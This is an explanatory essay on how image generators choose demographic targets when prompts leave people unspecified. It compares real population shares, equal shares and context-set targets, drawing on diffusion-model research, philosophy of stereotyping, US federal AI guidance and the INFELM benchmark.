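# Real demographics or equal shares: stereotype accuracy and the choice of target when image generators are debiased

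## What an image generator must decide when a prompt leaves people unspecified

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E are well-known examples, and Google and OpenAI sell others under the Gemini and GPT names. The prompt "a doctor" gives only an occupation, but the picture will normally show someone with an apparent gender, age and skin colour. Such a prompt is underspecified because it leaves open attributes that the picture must show.

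Over many requests, these details form a pattern. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 for "a person" and three near-synonyms, 400 times for each wording. More than 96% of the people looked white, and Gemini leaned towards women while GPT leaned towards men. Developers who want to correct such a skew must first choose a target, which could be the shares found in some real population, equal shares, or a mix that changes with the setting.

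### From a prompt to a picture

Commercial developers publish little about how their systems work, but researchers can inspect open ones. Most of these are diffusion models or close relatives. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that these models share. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. A large neural network uses those numbers to build a compressed image, and a decoder expands it into pixels.

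The network learns its job from captioned pictures that the developers have deliberately spoiled. They take a compressed picture z₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

As t rises, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows, until hardly any picture remains. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the value of t and the caption. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in its input, and the program removes some of it. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used 28 such steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

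They also looked at when details missing from the prompt are set. They trained a language model to read the network's internal state partway through a run and answer questions about the final picture, including things the prompt didn't mention. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as at step 21. Its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal between those steps, which suggests that those details are set later, though a wrong answer at step 6 might only mean that the language model missed something already there.

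Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied gender more directly in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each one male or female. They then tested, layer by layer, how well a simple linear rule could tell the two sets apart from the network's internal activity. The rule worked best just after the self-attention layers, where regions of the emerging image exchange information, and less well after the cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in. The prompt had left gender unspecified, so it was determined as the image formed from the starting noise. The same prompt may produce a different person when the starting noise is different.

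The noise is random, but it need not produce men and women equally often. If most captioned pictures of doctors in the training data show men, most starting points will lead to a picture of a man. The prompt's wording can also skew the result. Smith and colleagues note that an encoder may associate "doctor" with men before any image exists.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that an English sentence can mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss's gender, but a picture of the scene usually shows it. They suggest that a generator can either keep the ambiguity, for example by drawing a stick figure or someone facing away from the viewer, or return several pictures that together cover the possible readings. So a generator must settle such details only when it depicts recognisable people, but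 that covers most ordinary use. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) report likewise says that details left ambiguous in the prompt "must be made concrete" to produce a good picture.

Prompts also leave details other than people unspecified. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a man counting money in a car", for which the generator must choose a currency, a number plate format and which side the steering wheel is on. A geocultural output is a picture of the people, dress, homes or streets of a country, region or culture, and its unstated details raise the same problem as the doctor's face.

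All such counts measure how people in the images look, not their identity, because an invented person has no ancestry to look up. Google's developers therefore measured perceived age, gender and skin tone.

### Base rates, targets and debiasing

A target distribution is the share of each group that a developer or user wants across many images made from one prompt. It has to describe a set of images because a single picture of a doctor cannot be 39% female. The term applies whatever shares the developer or user chooses. For example, *DebiasPI* (2025), a method that steers a generator by rewriting its prompts, can target a uniform distribution or one that emphasizes particular traits.

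A base rate is a group's actual share of a stated population, and it can vary widely with the population chosen. In 2025, women made up 39.2% of active US physicians, 67.2% of paediatricians and 7.0% of orthopaedic surgeons, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). All three figures are base rates for women doctors, and the prompt "a doctor" does not specify which one to use.

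Debiasing means any change to data, model or prompt meant to move outputs towards a target distribution. Many researchers aim for equal shares, but the technique does not require them. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a run steered towards 70% men and 30% women, intended to simulate the demographics of a particular place.

Smith and colleagues sort researchers' fairness goals into three families. Demographic parity means showing groups in equal shares whatever the real statistics are, such as half men and half women for every job. Proportional representation means matching an outside baseline, typically labour statistics or a census. Performance parity means that the generator draws members of every group equally well and follows prompts about them equally closely.

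The choice here is between demographic parity, which gives every listed group the same share, and proportional representation, which follows base rates. These targets prescribe different numbers for the same set of pictures unless the real shares happen to be equal. Performance parity is compatible with either, because a generator could draw women surgeons and men surgeons equally well and still show any ratio of the two.

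### One hundred doctors

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that makes the target explicit before generating any images. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4o proposes groups and their shares, with sources and a confidence score, and the system then writes a separate prompt for each group. Their example for "doctor" has a target of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The example names no country, and the system defaults to global statistics, but the figures are very close to the AAMC's US figures of 55.8% White, 20.2% Asian and 5.4% Black. They are best read as a language model's version of the US shares, which is adequate for an example but doesn't replace the official count.

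Nizam and Davis convert shares into image counts by multiplying each share by the number of images and rounding, then adjusting by one if the total is wrong. The table applies this rule to 100 images and to four.

| Group | Proportional, 100 images | Parity, 100 images | Proportional, 4 images | Parity, 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Asian | 20 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 6 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
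| Other | 19 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the proportional set to the parity set removes 30 White doctors and adds 19 Black, 5 Asian and 6 other doctors. In a proportional set of only four images, the 5.8% Black share rounds down to zero, so a user who always asks for four images would never see a Black doctor.

A generator could draw each doctor at random with the target odds instead of filling quotas, but it would then hit the target only on average. Under the proportional target, sets of 100 would usually contain between 45 and 65 White doctors, and about 79% of four-image sets would contain no Black doctor, compared with about 32% under parity. Two developers with the same target can therefore give users rather different sets of images if one fills quotas and the other draws at random.

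The row marked "other" probably consists largely of Hispanic doctors and doctors whose race nobody recorded. The AAMC lists 6.8% of physicians as Hispanic, 1.7% as multiracial, 1.3% as other, under half a percent in two Indigenous categories, and 8.5% as of unknown race or ethnicity, which together come to nearly 19%. Any such gap in the records affects the proportional target. Leaving out doctors of unknown race or ethnicity, for example, raises the White share from about 56% to about 61%.

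A different weakness of the parity target is that each group's share depends on how many groups are listed. With four groups, each gets 25%. If Hispanic doctors are listed separately, there are five groups and each gets 20%. With all eight of the AAMC's named categories, each gets 12.5%, including Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are about 0.1% of US physicians. Splitting a category doesn't distort a proportional target in this way, because the parts still add up to the old share.

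The same arithmetic applies to gender and age. A proportional set of 100 US doctors would have 39 women and 61 men, while a parity set would have 50 of each. Among US physicians, 16.5% are under 40, about 59% are 40 to 64, and 24.3% are 65 or older. Parity across those three age bands would put 33 or 34 doctors in each.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who objects that an image generator's pictures of doctors are "stereotypical" may mean that people's beliefs about doctors are false, that the pictures misrepresent who doctors are, or that the pictures should look different whatever the facts are. Different evidence is relevant to each of these complaints.

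Some psychologists use the word "stereotype" neutrally, although in everyday speech it usually implies that a belief is false. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* defines stereotypes as "beliefs about the attributes of social groups", whether or not they are true. Researchers can then measure a stereotype's accuracy by asking people what they believe about a group and comparing the answers with data on the group. For example, the belief that most US doctors are men is correct. Someone who puts the figure at 90% has the direction right but overestimates the size, which is called exaggeration.

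This kind of check works only for descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what members of a group typically are or do. Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what they ought to be or do. A workforce survey can confirm or refute "most surgeons are men", but not "surgeons should be men". Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, measured both kinds by asking people how typical and how desirable various characteristics were for males and females of different ages. People tend to be surprised when someone departs from a descriptive stereotype and angry when someone breaks a prescriptive one.

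A generator learns from captioned images, not from people's considered opinions, so its pictures can be inaccurate even when public belief is accurate. Suppose the public correctly believes that about 61% of US doctors are men, but a generator draws men 95 times in 100. To check the pictures, an auditor needs a population to compare them with, a way of counting, and a tolerance, since 58 men in 100 is presumably close enough to 61. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), a toolkit that tests people and machines against population benchmarks such as US Census data, scores both the direction and the size of an error. It counts overestimating a real gap as an error, as well as wrongly treating a gap as closed.

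What the pictures should show is still an open question. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a review of automated decision-making, distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between data and the world as it currently is, from societal bias, in which the data accurately record something objectionable. For example, it argues that even a perfect measurement of crime, free of any error from skewed policing, would still reflect how a society defines crime and treats its members. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the world as it is with the world as it should be, and cites Google's image search as a case where the second served as the norm.

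A proportional target, like a parity target, is a choice about what pictures should show. Official statistics provide the proportions, but they don't establish that pictures should match them. Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't justify their targets, and want them to do so whether the target is real statistics or a 50/50 split.

Researchers take three positions on how often an image generator should show each group when a prompt leaves people unspecified. The first is that the pictures should match each group's real share of the population the prompt refers to. The second is that every listed group should appear equally often, whatever its current share. The third is that no single target suits every prompt, so the context, the place or the user should set it, and whoever sets it should disclose it.

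## The case for matching real demographic shares

Supporters of a proportional target want a generator's pictures to be representative of the people they depict. In a 2021 paper, Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy traced the word "representative" through statistics, politics and machine learning and found that it has several meanings. It can describe a typical case, an inclusive group, or a sample that mirrors the population, with each group having the same share of the sample as of the population. Smith and colleagues likewise describe proportional representation as "mirroring reality".

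### Matching shares or drawing the commonest person

An image generator that follows real demographic shares would still show the minority in each occupation. If an occupation is 60% women and 40% men, and the generator picks each person's gender at random with those odds, 100 pictures will show about 60 women and 40 men. The men would disappear only if the generator always drew the most common kind of worker. Supporters of a proportional target should object to that result more strongly than to parity, because a set with only women misses the real shares by 40 percentage points, while a 50/50 set misses them by 10.

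Always choosing the most common case makes sense when the task is to guess the gender of individual workers. If 60% of the workers are women, the best strategy is to guess "woman" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing "woman" at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But always choosing "woman" represents the group very poorly, because it leaves out the 40% who are men.

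Generators can drift towards that rule. Smith and colleagues call this distribution sharpening: the network exaggerates the skews in its training data and defaults to the most probable group. A simple way to model it is to raise each share to a power k and rescale, so that a group with share p in a two-group occupation gets

p′ = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 1, the 60% share stays at 60%. It rises to 69% with k = 2 and 88% with k = 5, and approaches 100% as k grows. So even if a generator's training data matched the workforce exactly, its images might not, and a developer who wanted real shares would still have to correct the generator.

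### Why accurate shares might matter

The main argument for real shares is that people learn about the world from pictures. Few people have met enough US orthopaedic surgeons to know that only 7% of them are women. For everyone else, a large set of images can work as testimony, giving them grounds for beliefs about things they haven't seen. A witness who knew the real figure but said that half of orthopaedic surgeons are women would mislead people, even with a good motive.

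Equal shares, though well meant, may also backfire. If pictures of surgeons always show equal numbers of men and women, a student has little reason to suspect that women are rare in the field or face obstacles there. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, raises this worry about media that show men and women equally represented in science. People with no other information would be unlikely to understand the difficulties of individual women scientists, including the prejudice they might face. Puddifoot concedes this even though most of the paper argues against relying on stereotypes. Using proportional pictures needn't mean endorsing a gap, even one that discrimination helped to produce, and it can make the gap visible to people who want to close it.

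Real shares also give outsiders a standard that the developer didn't invent. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi, in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within a 5% band around US workforce figures. Anyone with the same figures can repeat the count and dispute the result. A developer who asks what the medical profession ought to look like applies its own politics for users who may not share them. An equal split is just as easy to count, but no outside fact determines which groups to include. A developer who uses statistics still has to choose a population, but critics can challenge that specific choice.

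Some users simply want a scene to look right. If a film-maker asks for the audience at a conference of orthopaedic surgeons, the crowd's demographic shares will be visible in a single picture. People who attend such conferences would notice if half the audience were women. This argument is much weaker for a portrait, because one woman orthopaedic surgeon is realistic.

### Gendler's dilemma

Philosophers have debated a more general version of the accuracy argument. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that people who avoid stereotypes for moral reasons can know less or reason worse as a result.

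Gendler begins with a problem from a CIA handbook. A pilot reports that the fighter plane that attacked him was Cambodian. In tests, he identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and wrongly identify 17 Vietnamese ones as Cambodian, so his report has a 12 in 29 (41%) chance of being right. Most people guess well over 50% because they neglect the base rate.

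In the second example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its attendants were black. The woman's mistake was offensive, and she overlooked that attendants wore uniforms, but she did not neglect the base rate.

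Gendler concludes that people who reject their society's racial stereotypes face a dilemma. They can either fail to take in facts about how groups differ, which repeats the error in the fighter problem, or take in those facts and then use mental effort to control the associations that follow.

For the first option, Gendler cites work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on insurance. Participants accepted higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods, but most of them, especially liberals, rejected the same kind of figures once they learned that the risk was correlated with racial composition. For the second, Gendler cites experiments by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a black experimenter than to a white one. Students with stronger automatic negative associations did worst. Gendler writes that living in a society structured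 by race "appears to make it impossible to be ...".

Gendler calls this a sad conclusion and does not recommend stereotyping. But the first half of the dilemma applies quite directly to image generators. A developer who replaces real shares with equal ones sets base rates aside for moral reasons, and people who learn from the pictures may form less accurate beliefs about the real shares.

### How far the replies apply to pictures

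Andy Egan, who also wrote about the dilemma in 2011, accepted that the conflict was real. As Madva reports in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, Egan described three options: using the categories unreflectively, using them while suppressing the bad inferences, or avoiding them and losing the base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* entry, Egan concluded that epistemic sacrifices for ethical values may be worth making. A developer could defend parity in the same way, admitting that equal numbers misinform people about surgeons but arguing that the gain for equality is worth it. The developer would then need evidence that the gain is real.

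Joshua Mugg replied in 2013 that Gendler had not shown that implicit racism has cognitive costs for the people who hold the biases. Regularly trying to suppress a bias might even strengthen mental control. Awareness of a negative stereotype can harm the performance of the people it targets, but that is not a cognitive cost to those who stereotype them. Mugg attributes people's difficulty in recognising faces of other races to sorting people into in-groups and out-groups, not to racism. These points are about human minds and have little bearing on what a set of pictures should contain. They also don't address the cognitive cost of ignoring base rates, which is the part of Gendler's argument that supports a proportional target.

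Puddifoot replies that even a stereotype that reflects real statistics can make people worse at judging individuals. In one experiment Puddifoot describes, participants watched identical footage of a woman. Those who believed she was a librarian were more likely to remember her glasses, while those who believed she was a waitress were more likely to remember her beer. In another experiment, 75% of participants called a shove violent when a black person shoved a white person, compared with 17% when the roles were reversed. An employer with detailed applications to read may therefore judge applicants more accurately by ignoring how rare women are in the field. Puddifoot concludes that failing to reflect social realities is often "the lesser of two epistemic evils".

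Puddifoot makes an exception for cases where people know nothing else about the individual, when an association that reflects real shares can improve a guess. An underspecified prompt such as "a doctor" fits this exception well because it refers to no real person whose qualifications or behaviour could be misread.

The problem could return when someone who has seen the pictures meets an actual doctor. Puddifoot imagines Pete, who grows up with media that cast women as nurturing and men as providers, and Anita, whose media show both as equally nurturing. Pete, unlike Anita, comes to respond automatically to women as more nurturing. If generated images work like Pete's media, accurate ones could make viewers worse at judging a particular woman surgeon. Experiments in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* give some support to this worry. Participants changed their explicit beliefs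 to fit what they learned about individuals, but their implicit beliefs kept following base rates even when those facts contradicted the stereotype.

Puddifoot proposes that people understand social inequalities explicitly while keeping their automatic responses egalitarian. Madva similarly suggests that people can keep their knowledge of stereotypes as long as it doesn't come to mind too readily. For image generators, this might mean showing balanced pictures with the real demographic figures in text beside them. That would preserve much of the information that Gendler worries about losing, but only for viewers who read the text. However, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *Morality Does Not Encroach* that complete harmony between moral and epistemic demands on belief is implausible.

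### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has made accuracy a condition of some AI purchases. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

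Image generation was part of the motive for the order, which cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes. But it defines LLMs by their natural-language responses and leaves to later guidance how agencies should decide whether to apply the principles to other AI models. It also sets no demographic target, so a developer can't use it to determine how many women to show among 100 surgeons.

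Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. It adopts the same two principles, neither of which sets a demographic share for any group. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

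The guidance took effect on March 11, 2026 and will lapse on December 11, 2027 unless OMB acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, was still seeking comments on a proposed contract clause. The clause would require contractors to ensure that their systems comply, whereas the March draft required only "commercial efforts" to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

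The order favours accuracy, but it doesn't clearly favour proportional targets. Correcting a generator that draws too few women doctors makes its pictures more accurate, but it also deliberately changes how the sexes appear, and the order's wording could be read to condemn that. Disclosure may make such a correction acceptable, because the order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. An openly stated parity target might then be acceptable too.

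### Whether a picture of a doctor makes a claim about doctors

The truth-seeking principle covers requests for factual information, and the prompt "a doctor" may not be one, since the user is asking for a picture rather than a workforce statistic. A picture of a female doctor isn't inaccurate, because many doctors are women. Critics of the testimony argument can extend this reasoning to a set of pictures and argue that if none of them makes a claim about doctors in general, the set contains no false claim.

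Supporters of real shares can answer that pictures can mislead without asserting anything. A thermometer makes no assertions, but people who trust a faulty one form false beliefs about the temperature. Similarly, someone who treats a generator's output as a sample of real doctors will misjudge the profession's demographics if the shares are wrong. Each picture may be unobjectionable on its own, since the error is in the shares across many pictures.

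The testimony argument is strongest when people use the images to learn about a real population and nobody has told them how the generator chose whom to show. A teacher who wants 100 images for a lesson on who works in US medicine is using them as evidence and needs real shares, but a designer who wants a friendly doctor for a greeting card isn't using the picture as evidence. If a developer tells users that it balances the people in its pictures by design, they also have little reason to treat those pictures as a sample of the real profession.

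## The case for showing groups equally

Supporters of a parity target read the prompt "a doctor" as a request for someone the word describes, not for a sample of the medical profession. The word applies to women doctors just as well as to men, so a generator that usually draws men adds a preference the user never expressed. About 61% of US doctors are men, but the user didn't mention the workforce. The argument applies only when the prompt leaves open who should appear, so it doesn't excuse the historically inaccurate images for which Google's Gemini became known.

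Supporters also want people from every group to be able to see themselves in every role. If 5.8% of the doctors pictured were Black, the share in Nizam and Davis's example, a user would need about 50 random pictures of doctors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one Black doctor. With four groups at equal shares, the user would need only 11.

Nobody chose the present shares as a standard. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, made this point in a 2017 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford asked, "Do we assume neutral is what we have in the world today?" and, if so, how developers should account for years of discrimination.

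With equal shares, developers also don't have to search for reliable statistics. US records of physicians' race are incomplete, and some countries, such as France, collect almost no official data on race. Nizam and Davis use equal shares as a fallback when such data is lacking. If a user asks their system for "demographically neutral" pictures, it shows groups equally unless the user sets a different split.

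### Harm to a group's standing

People who object to pictures that show groups unequally often cite representational harm. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Crawford and two colleagues distinguished it from allocational harm, which occurs when a system unfairly denies people an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Image generators are rarely used to decide who gets a loan or a job, but their pictures can affect what people believe about a group.

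In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied image tagging, in which software labels pictures with words. They argue that a tagging system does representational harm when it helps reproduce a social hierarchy by casting some groups as inferior or confining them to subordinate positions. The harm is to the group's standing, so it affects all members and can occur without an individual victim.

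They describe four types of harm. Software that sorts every face into one of two genders reifies groups by treating contested boundaries as natural and fixed. Tagging female doctors as nurses stereotypes women. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume" demeans the group, and having tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah erases Judaism.

The taxonomy supports the case for parity because it counts some accurate outputs as harmful. Some taggers tend to label men by profession and women by appearance. Katzman and colleagues consider this harmful even when every tag is correct, because it suggests that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. By the same reasoning, a set of 100 images of orthopaedic surgeons with seven women could match the US figures and still reinforce the idea that surgery is for men.

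But the same paper contains an argument against forcing groups to look alike. Making the tags for Black and white football players equally distributed might remove a stereotype, but it might also deny that race has shaped the players' lives, which would be a form of erasure. Similarly, showing prisoners in equal racial shares would hide any racial disparity in who goes to prison.

### Three meanings of "diverse"

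Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, separate three ideas that people tend to confuse when they ask for diverse groups. Their example is a Sikh festival in Vancouver that drew about 50,000 people in 2017. The crowd was not diverse in the egalitarian sense, because nearly everyone belonged to one religion. It was diverse in the representative sense if the main Sikh sects were present in the same shares as among North American Sikhs. The normic sense measures how far a group departs from what people treat as the norm. The crowd was diverse in this sense too, because the norm in Canada is Christian and most of the crowd were not Christian.

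A parity target maximises egalitarian diversity. The commonest measure of it is Blau's index:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here each p is a group's share, and D is the chance that two random draws come from different groups. With two genders, D is at most 0.5. US physicians are 39.2% women and score 0.48, so moving from real shares to equal ones would hardly change the score. Orthopaedic surgeons score only 0.13. A set of 100 women surgeons would score zero, but if men are the norm, it would be as diverse as possible in the normic sense.

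The usual arguments for parity don't all support egalitarian diversity. Representational harm concerns groups ranked lower in a hierarchy, so it gives a reason to show more women surgeons but little reason to show more male paediatricians, while a parity target does both. For everyone to see themselves in every role, each group has to be present, which a developer could achieve with a minimum share of, say, 10%. Steel and colleagues discuss a similar idea for citizen panels that advise on policy. On one account, such a panel should include the social groups in the wider society, though not necessarily in the same proportions.

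Supporters of parity can also argue that an equal split by gender is less arbitrary than it may look. Women are about half of the general population, so a 50/50 split in images of doctors is proportional to that population instead of to the profession. This argument doesn't work for race, because racial groups differ greatly in size.

### Judging people by accurate statistics

Philosophers have asked whether it can be wrong to judge someone by a statistic that is true of their group. Gendler answered that people sometimes have to choose between fairness and accuracy, but Basu (2020) denies this in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*.

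Basu imagines a restaurant where 90% of the valets are black. A customer in a hurry sees a black man standing outside and takes him for a valet. The chance that he is one also depends on how many of the restaurant's customers are black, but Basu assumes that the customer's evidence is strong. The man can still complain, because the customer has treated him as an object to predict, much as an astronomer treats a planet. Courts are also reluctant to rely on statistics alone. If a bus hits a car at night and one company runs 80% of the town's buses, that figure won't by itself win a case against the company, though testimony from a less reliable eyewitness might.

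Basu's explanation is moral encroachment, the view that the greater the moral risk in a belief, the more evidence a person needs to be justified in holding it. The customer doesn't have enough evidence, so withholding judgement is both fair and rational. Basu admits that people might manipulate a standard that changes with the moral stakes, and that such a standard might leave them freer to form careless beliefs about dominant groups than about marginalised ones.

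Bolinger (2020), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, describes the harm in more detail. To accept something, in Bolinger's sense, is to take it for granted and stop looking for evidence against it. Whether that is rational depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. In the Cosmos Club case, the woman who took John Hope Franklin for an attendant stood to get her coat slightly sooner. One such mistake does limited damage, but many people make the same inference from the same visible trait. Together they deprive black people of chances to show authority and status, and each person who relies on the inference adds to that harm.

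These arguments don't rule out every use of group statistics. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) rejects the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that treating people as individuals is a matter of respect and is compatible with generalising about them. In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly (2025) says that judging people by group membership is sometimes acceptable. According to a summary on Zeringue's blog (2025), Beeghly holds that wrongful cases involve clusters of wrongs that target groups for violence and marginalisation.

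### When the doctor is nobody

In the valet and Cosmos Club cases, the mistake harms a real person, but a generated picture of a doctor shows no real person who could be wronged as Franklin was. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) identifies two sets of people whom captioning software could harm, those in the pictures and those who receive the captions. When the people in the pictures are invented, any harm must fall on the viewers or on the real groups that the invented people seem to belong to.

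One of Bolinger's own examples suggests that such inferences can be harmless. A hobbyist reads an old court case about a bus accident, learns that one company ran 90% of the buses, concludes that it was responsible, and never deals with the company. Bolinger thinks this is fine, although a judge could not rule on the same evidence. Someone who generates one picture of a doctor for a greeting card is in much the same position as the hobbyist.

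Bolinger's point about patterns applies better to image generators. A generator with millions of users could help teach the shortcut that caused trouble at the Cosmos Club. If people see hundreds of pictures of male surgeons and then mistake a real woman surgeon for a nurse, the mistake harms her, even though none of the pictures showed her. This argument needs evidence that pictures change what viewers believe or do, and that seeing people in unexpected roles helps.

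Even with that evidence, the argument wouldn't directly support equal shares. Basu and Bolinger advise people to look for more evidence before they judge, for example by waiting for an attendant in uniform. A generator could request more detail from the user, but if it has to draw someone, the prompt contains no further evidence. Raising the chance of showing a woman from 39% to 50% doesn't treat anyone more as an individual. The worry about patterns applies mainly to large skews, which viewers could easily turn into a rule, so it is a stronger objection to using real shares for orthopaedic surgeons, 93% of whom are men, than for doctors in general.

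### Equal shares for which groups?

Under parity, each group's share depends on how many groups are listed, as the physician categories showed. The table gives some lists that researchers use and one that adds a third gender.

| List | Number of groups | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 2 | 50% |
| Male, female and non-binary | 3 | 33.3% |
| Five bands of skin tone | 5 | 20% |
| Six Fitzpatrick skin types, from dermatology | 6 | 16.7% |
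| Seven race labels in the FairFace dataset | 7 | 14.3% |
| Ten tones on the Monk scale | 10 | 10% |

FairFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, has separate labels for East Asian and Southeast Asian people. Under parity, the two groups together get 28.6% of the pictures. If a developer merges them, their combined share falls to 16.7%, and each of the other five groups rises from 14.3% to 16.7%. If the developer adds a third gender, women's share of the pictures of doctors falls from 50% to 33.3%, which is below their real share of US physicians.

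Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes described the difficulty in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries has to guess where a man lives. Great Britain and Ireland each seem as likely as France, but so do the British Isles as a whole, and these judgements can't all be right. The argument that an unspecified prompt gives no reason to favour any group has the same weakness, because it doesn't determine what counts as one group.

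The best reply is that a parity target is a policy, not an estimate, and a policy can treat certain units equally if there is a good reason to pick those units. Every US state has two senators, so dividing Dakota Territory into two states in 1889 gave its people four senators instead of two. Few people conclude that equal representation of states is incoherent, though many think it unfair. A developer could similarly choose groups that have faced exclusion from a role, publish the list and defend it. To limit the effect of splitting a group, the developer could also set shares in two stages. Asian people would get one sixth of the pictures, and East Asian and Southeast Asian people would each get half of that, so the other groups' shares wouldn't change.

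This reply meets the charge of inconsistency, but it gives up much of parity's claim to neutrality, because someone has to choose the groups.

### How benchmarks adopt equal shares

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses parity as a target with little argument for it. The researchers, who work at TikTok, tested nine image generators released in 2024 or earlier. They wrote 246 prompts on subjects such as jobs, wealth, crime and beauty, and made 100 pictures for each. Software then labelled the people as male or female and sorted their skin tones into five bands, each covering two tones of the Monk scale.

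The benchmark compares the results with a reference distribution. Jin and colleagues note that this could come from official statistics, but they "assume that the demographic groups are equally distributed" and give no reason for that choice. Their bias score is

b = (1/Z) Σ |n_g/N − p_g|

where n_g/N is a group's share of the pictures, p_g is its target share, and Z is the largest total gap possible. The score runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when every picture shows the same group. With two genders, a set with 80% men scores 0.6.

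A group passes if its share is within 20% of its target in relative terms, which allows 40% to 60% for each gender and 16% to 24% for each of the five skin-tone bands. Jin and colleagues also treat a generator as fair overall if b is below 0.2, which is a looser test for skin tone. A generator could show one band in 5% of pictures, divide the rest equally among the other four, and still pass with a b of 0.19.

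None of the nine generators scored below 0.2 on either gender or skin tone. DALL-E 3 had the lowest gender score, 0.36, which is equivalent to a 68/32 split, while RealisticVision v6.0 scored 0.87, or about 94/6. These skews are large, but an accurate generator would also fail the benchmark. One that matched US physicians, 39.2% of whom are women, would score 0.22. For "a convict", a generator would have to show at least 40% women to pass, although more than nine in ten US prisoners are men.

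The 20% tolerance comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for detecting hiring discrimination that compares the rates at which employers select applicants from different groups. If 39 women and 61 men apply and the employer hires the same fraction of each, about 39% of the new staff will be women, and the employer passes. Equal hiring rates therefore produce shares proportional to the applicant pool. Jin and colleagues apply the idea to counts of pictures, which leads to equal shares only if one assumes that equal numbers of each group applied.

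Smith and colleagues found that most targets were not justified. They name several other papers that set a uniform target and single out INFELM as one of the few with a clear pass mark. They warn that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly, for instance by drawing its members less well.

Researchers have a better argument for equal numbers in training data. Katzman and colleagues explain that those who compare datasets against a uniform distribution worry that software will work less well for groups with too few examples. This concern is a reason to collect enough pictures of women surgeons, but not to show them in any particular share of the output.

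## The case for letting context, place or user set the target

Supporters of the third position want the context, the place or the user to set the target. They point out that equal shares may be harmless on greeting cards but would be absurd in a picture of the US Founding Fathers. Their best-known example is a failure at Google.

### Google's Gemini images of February 2024

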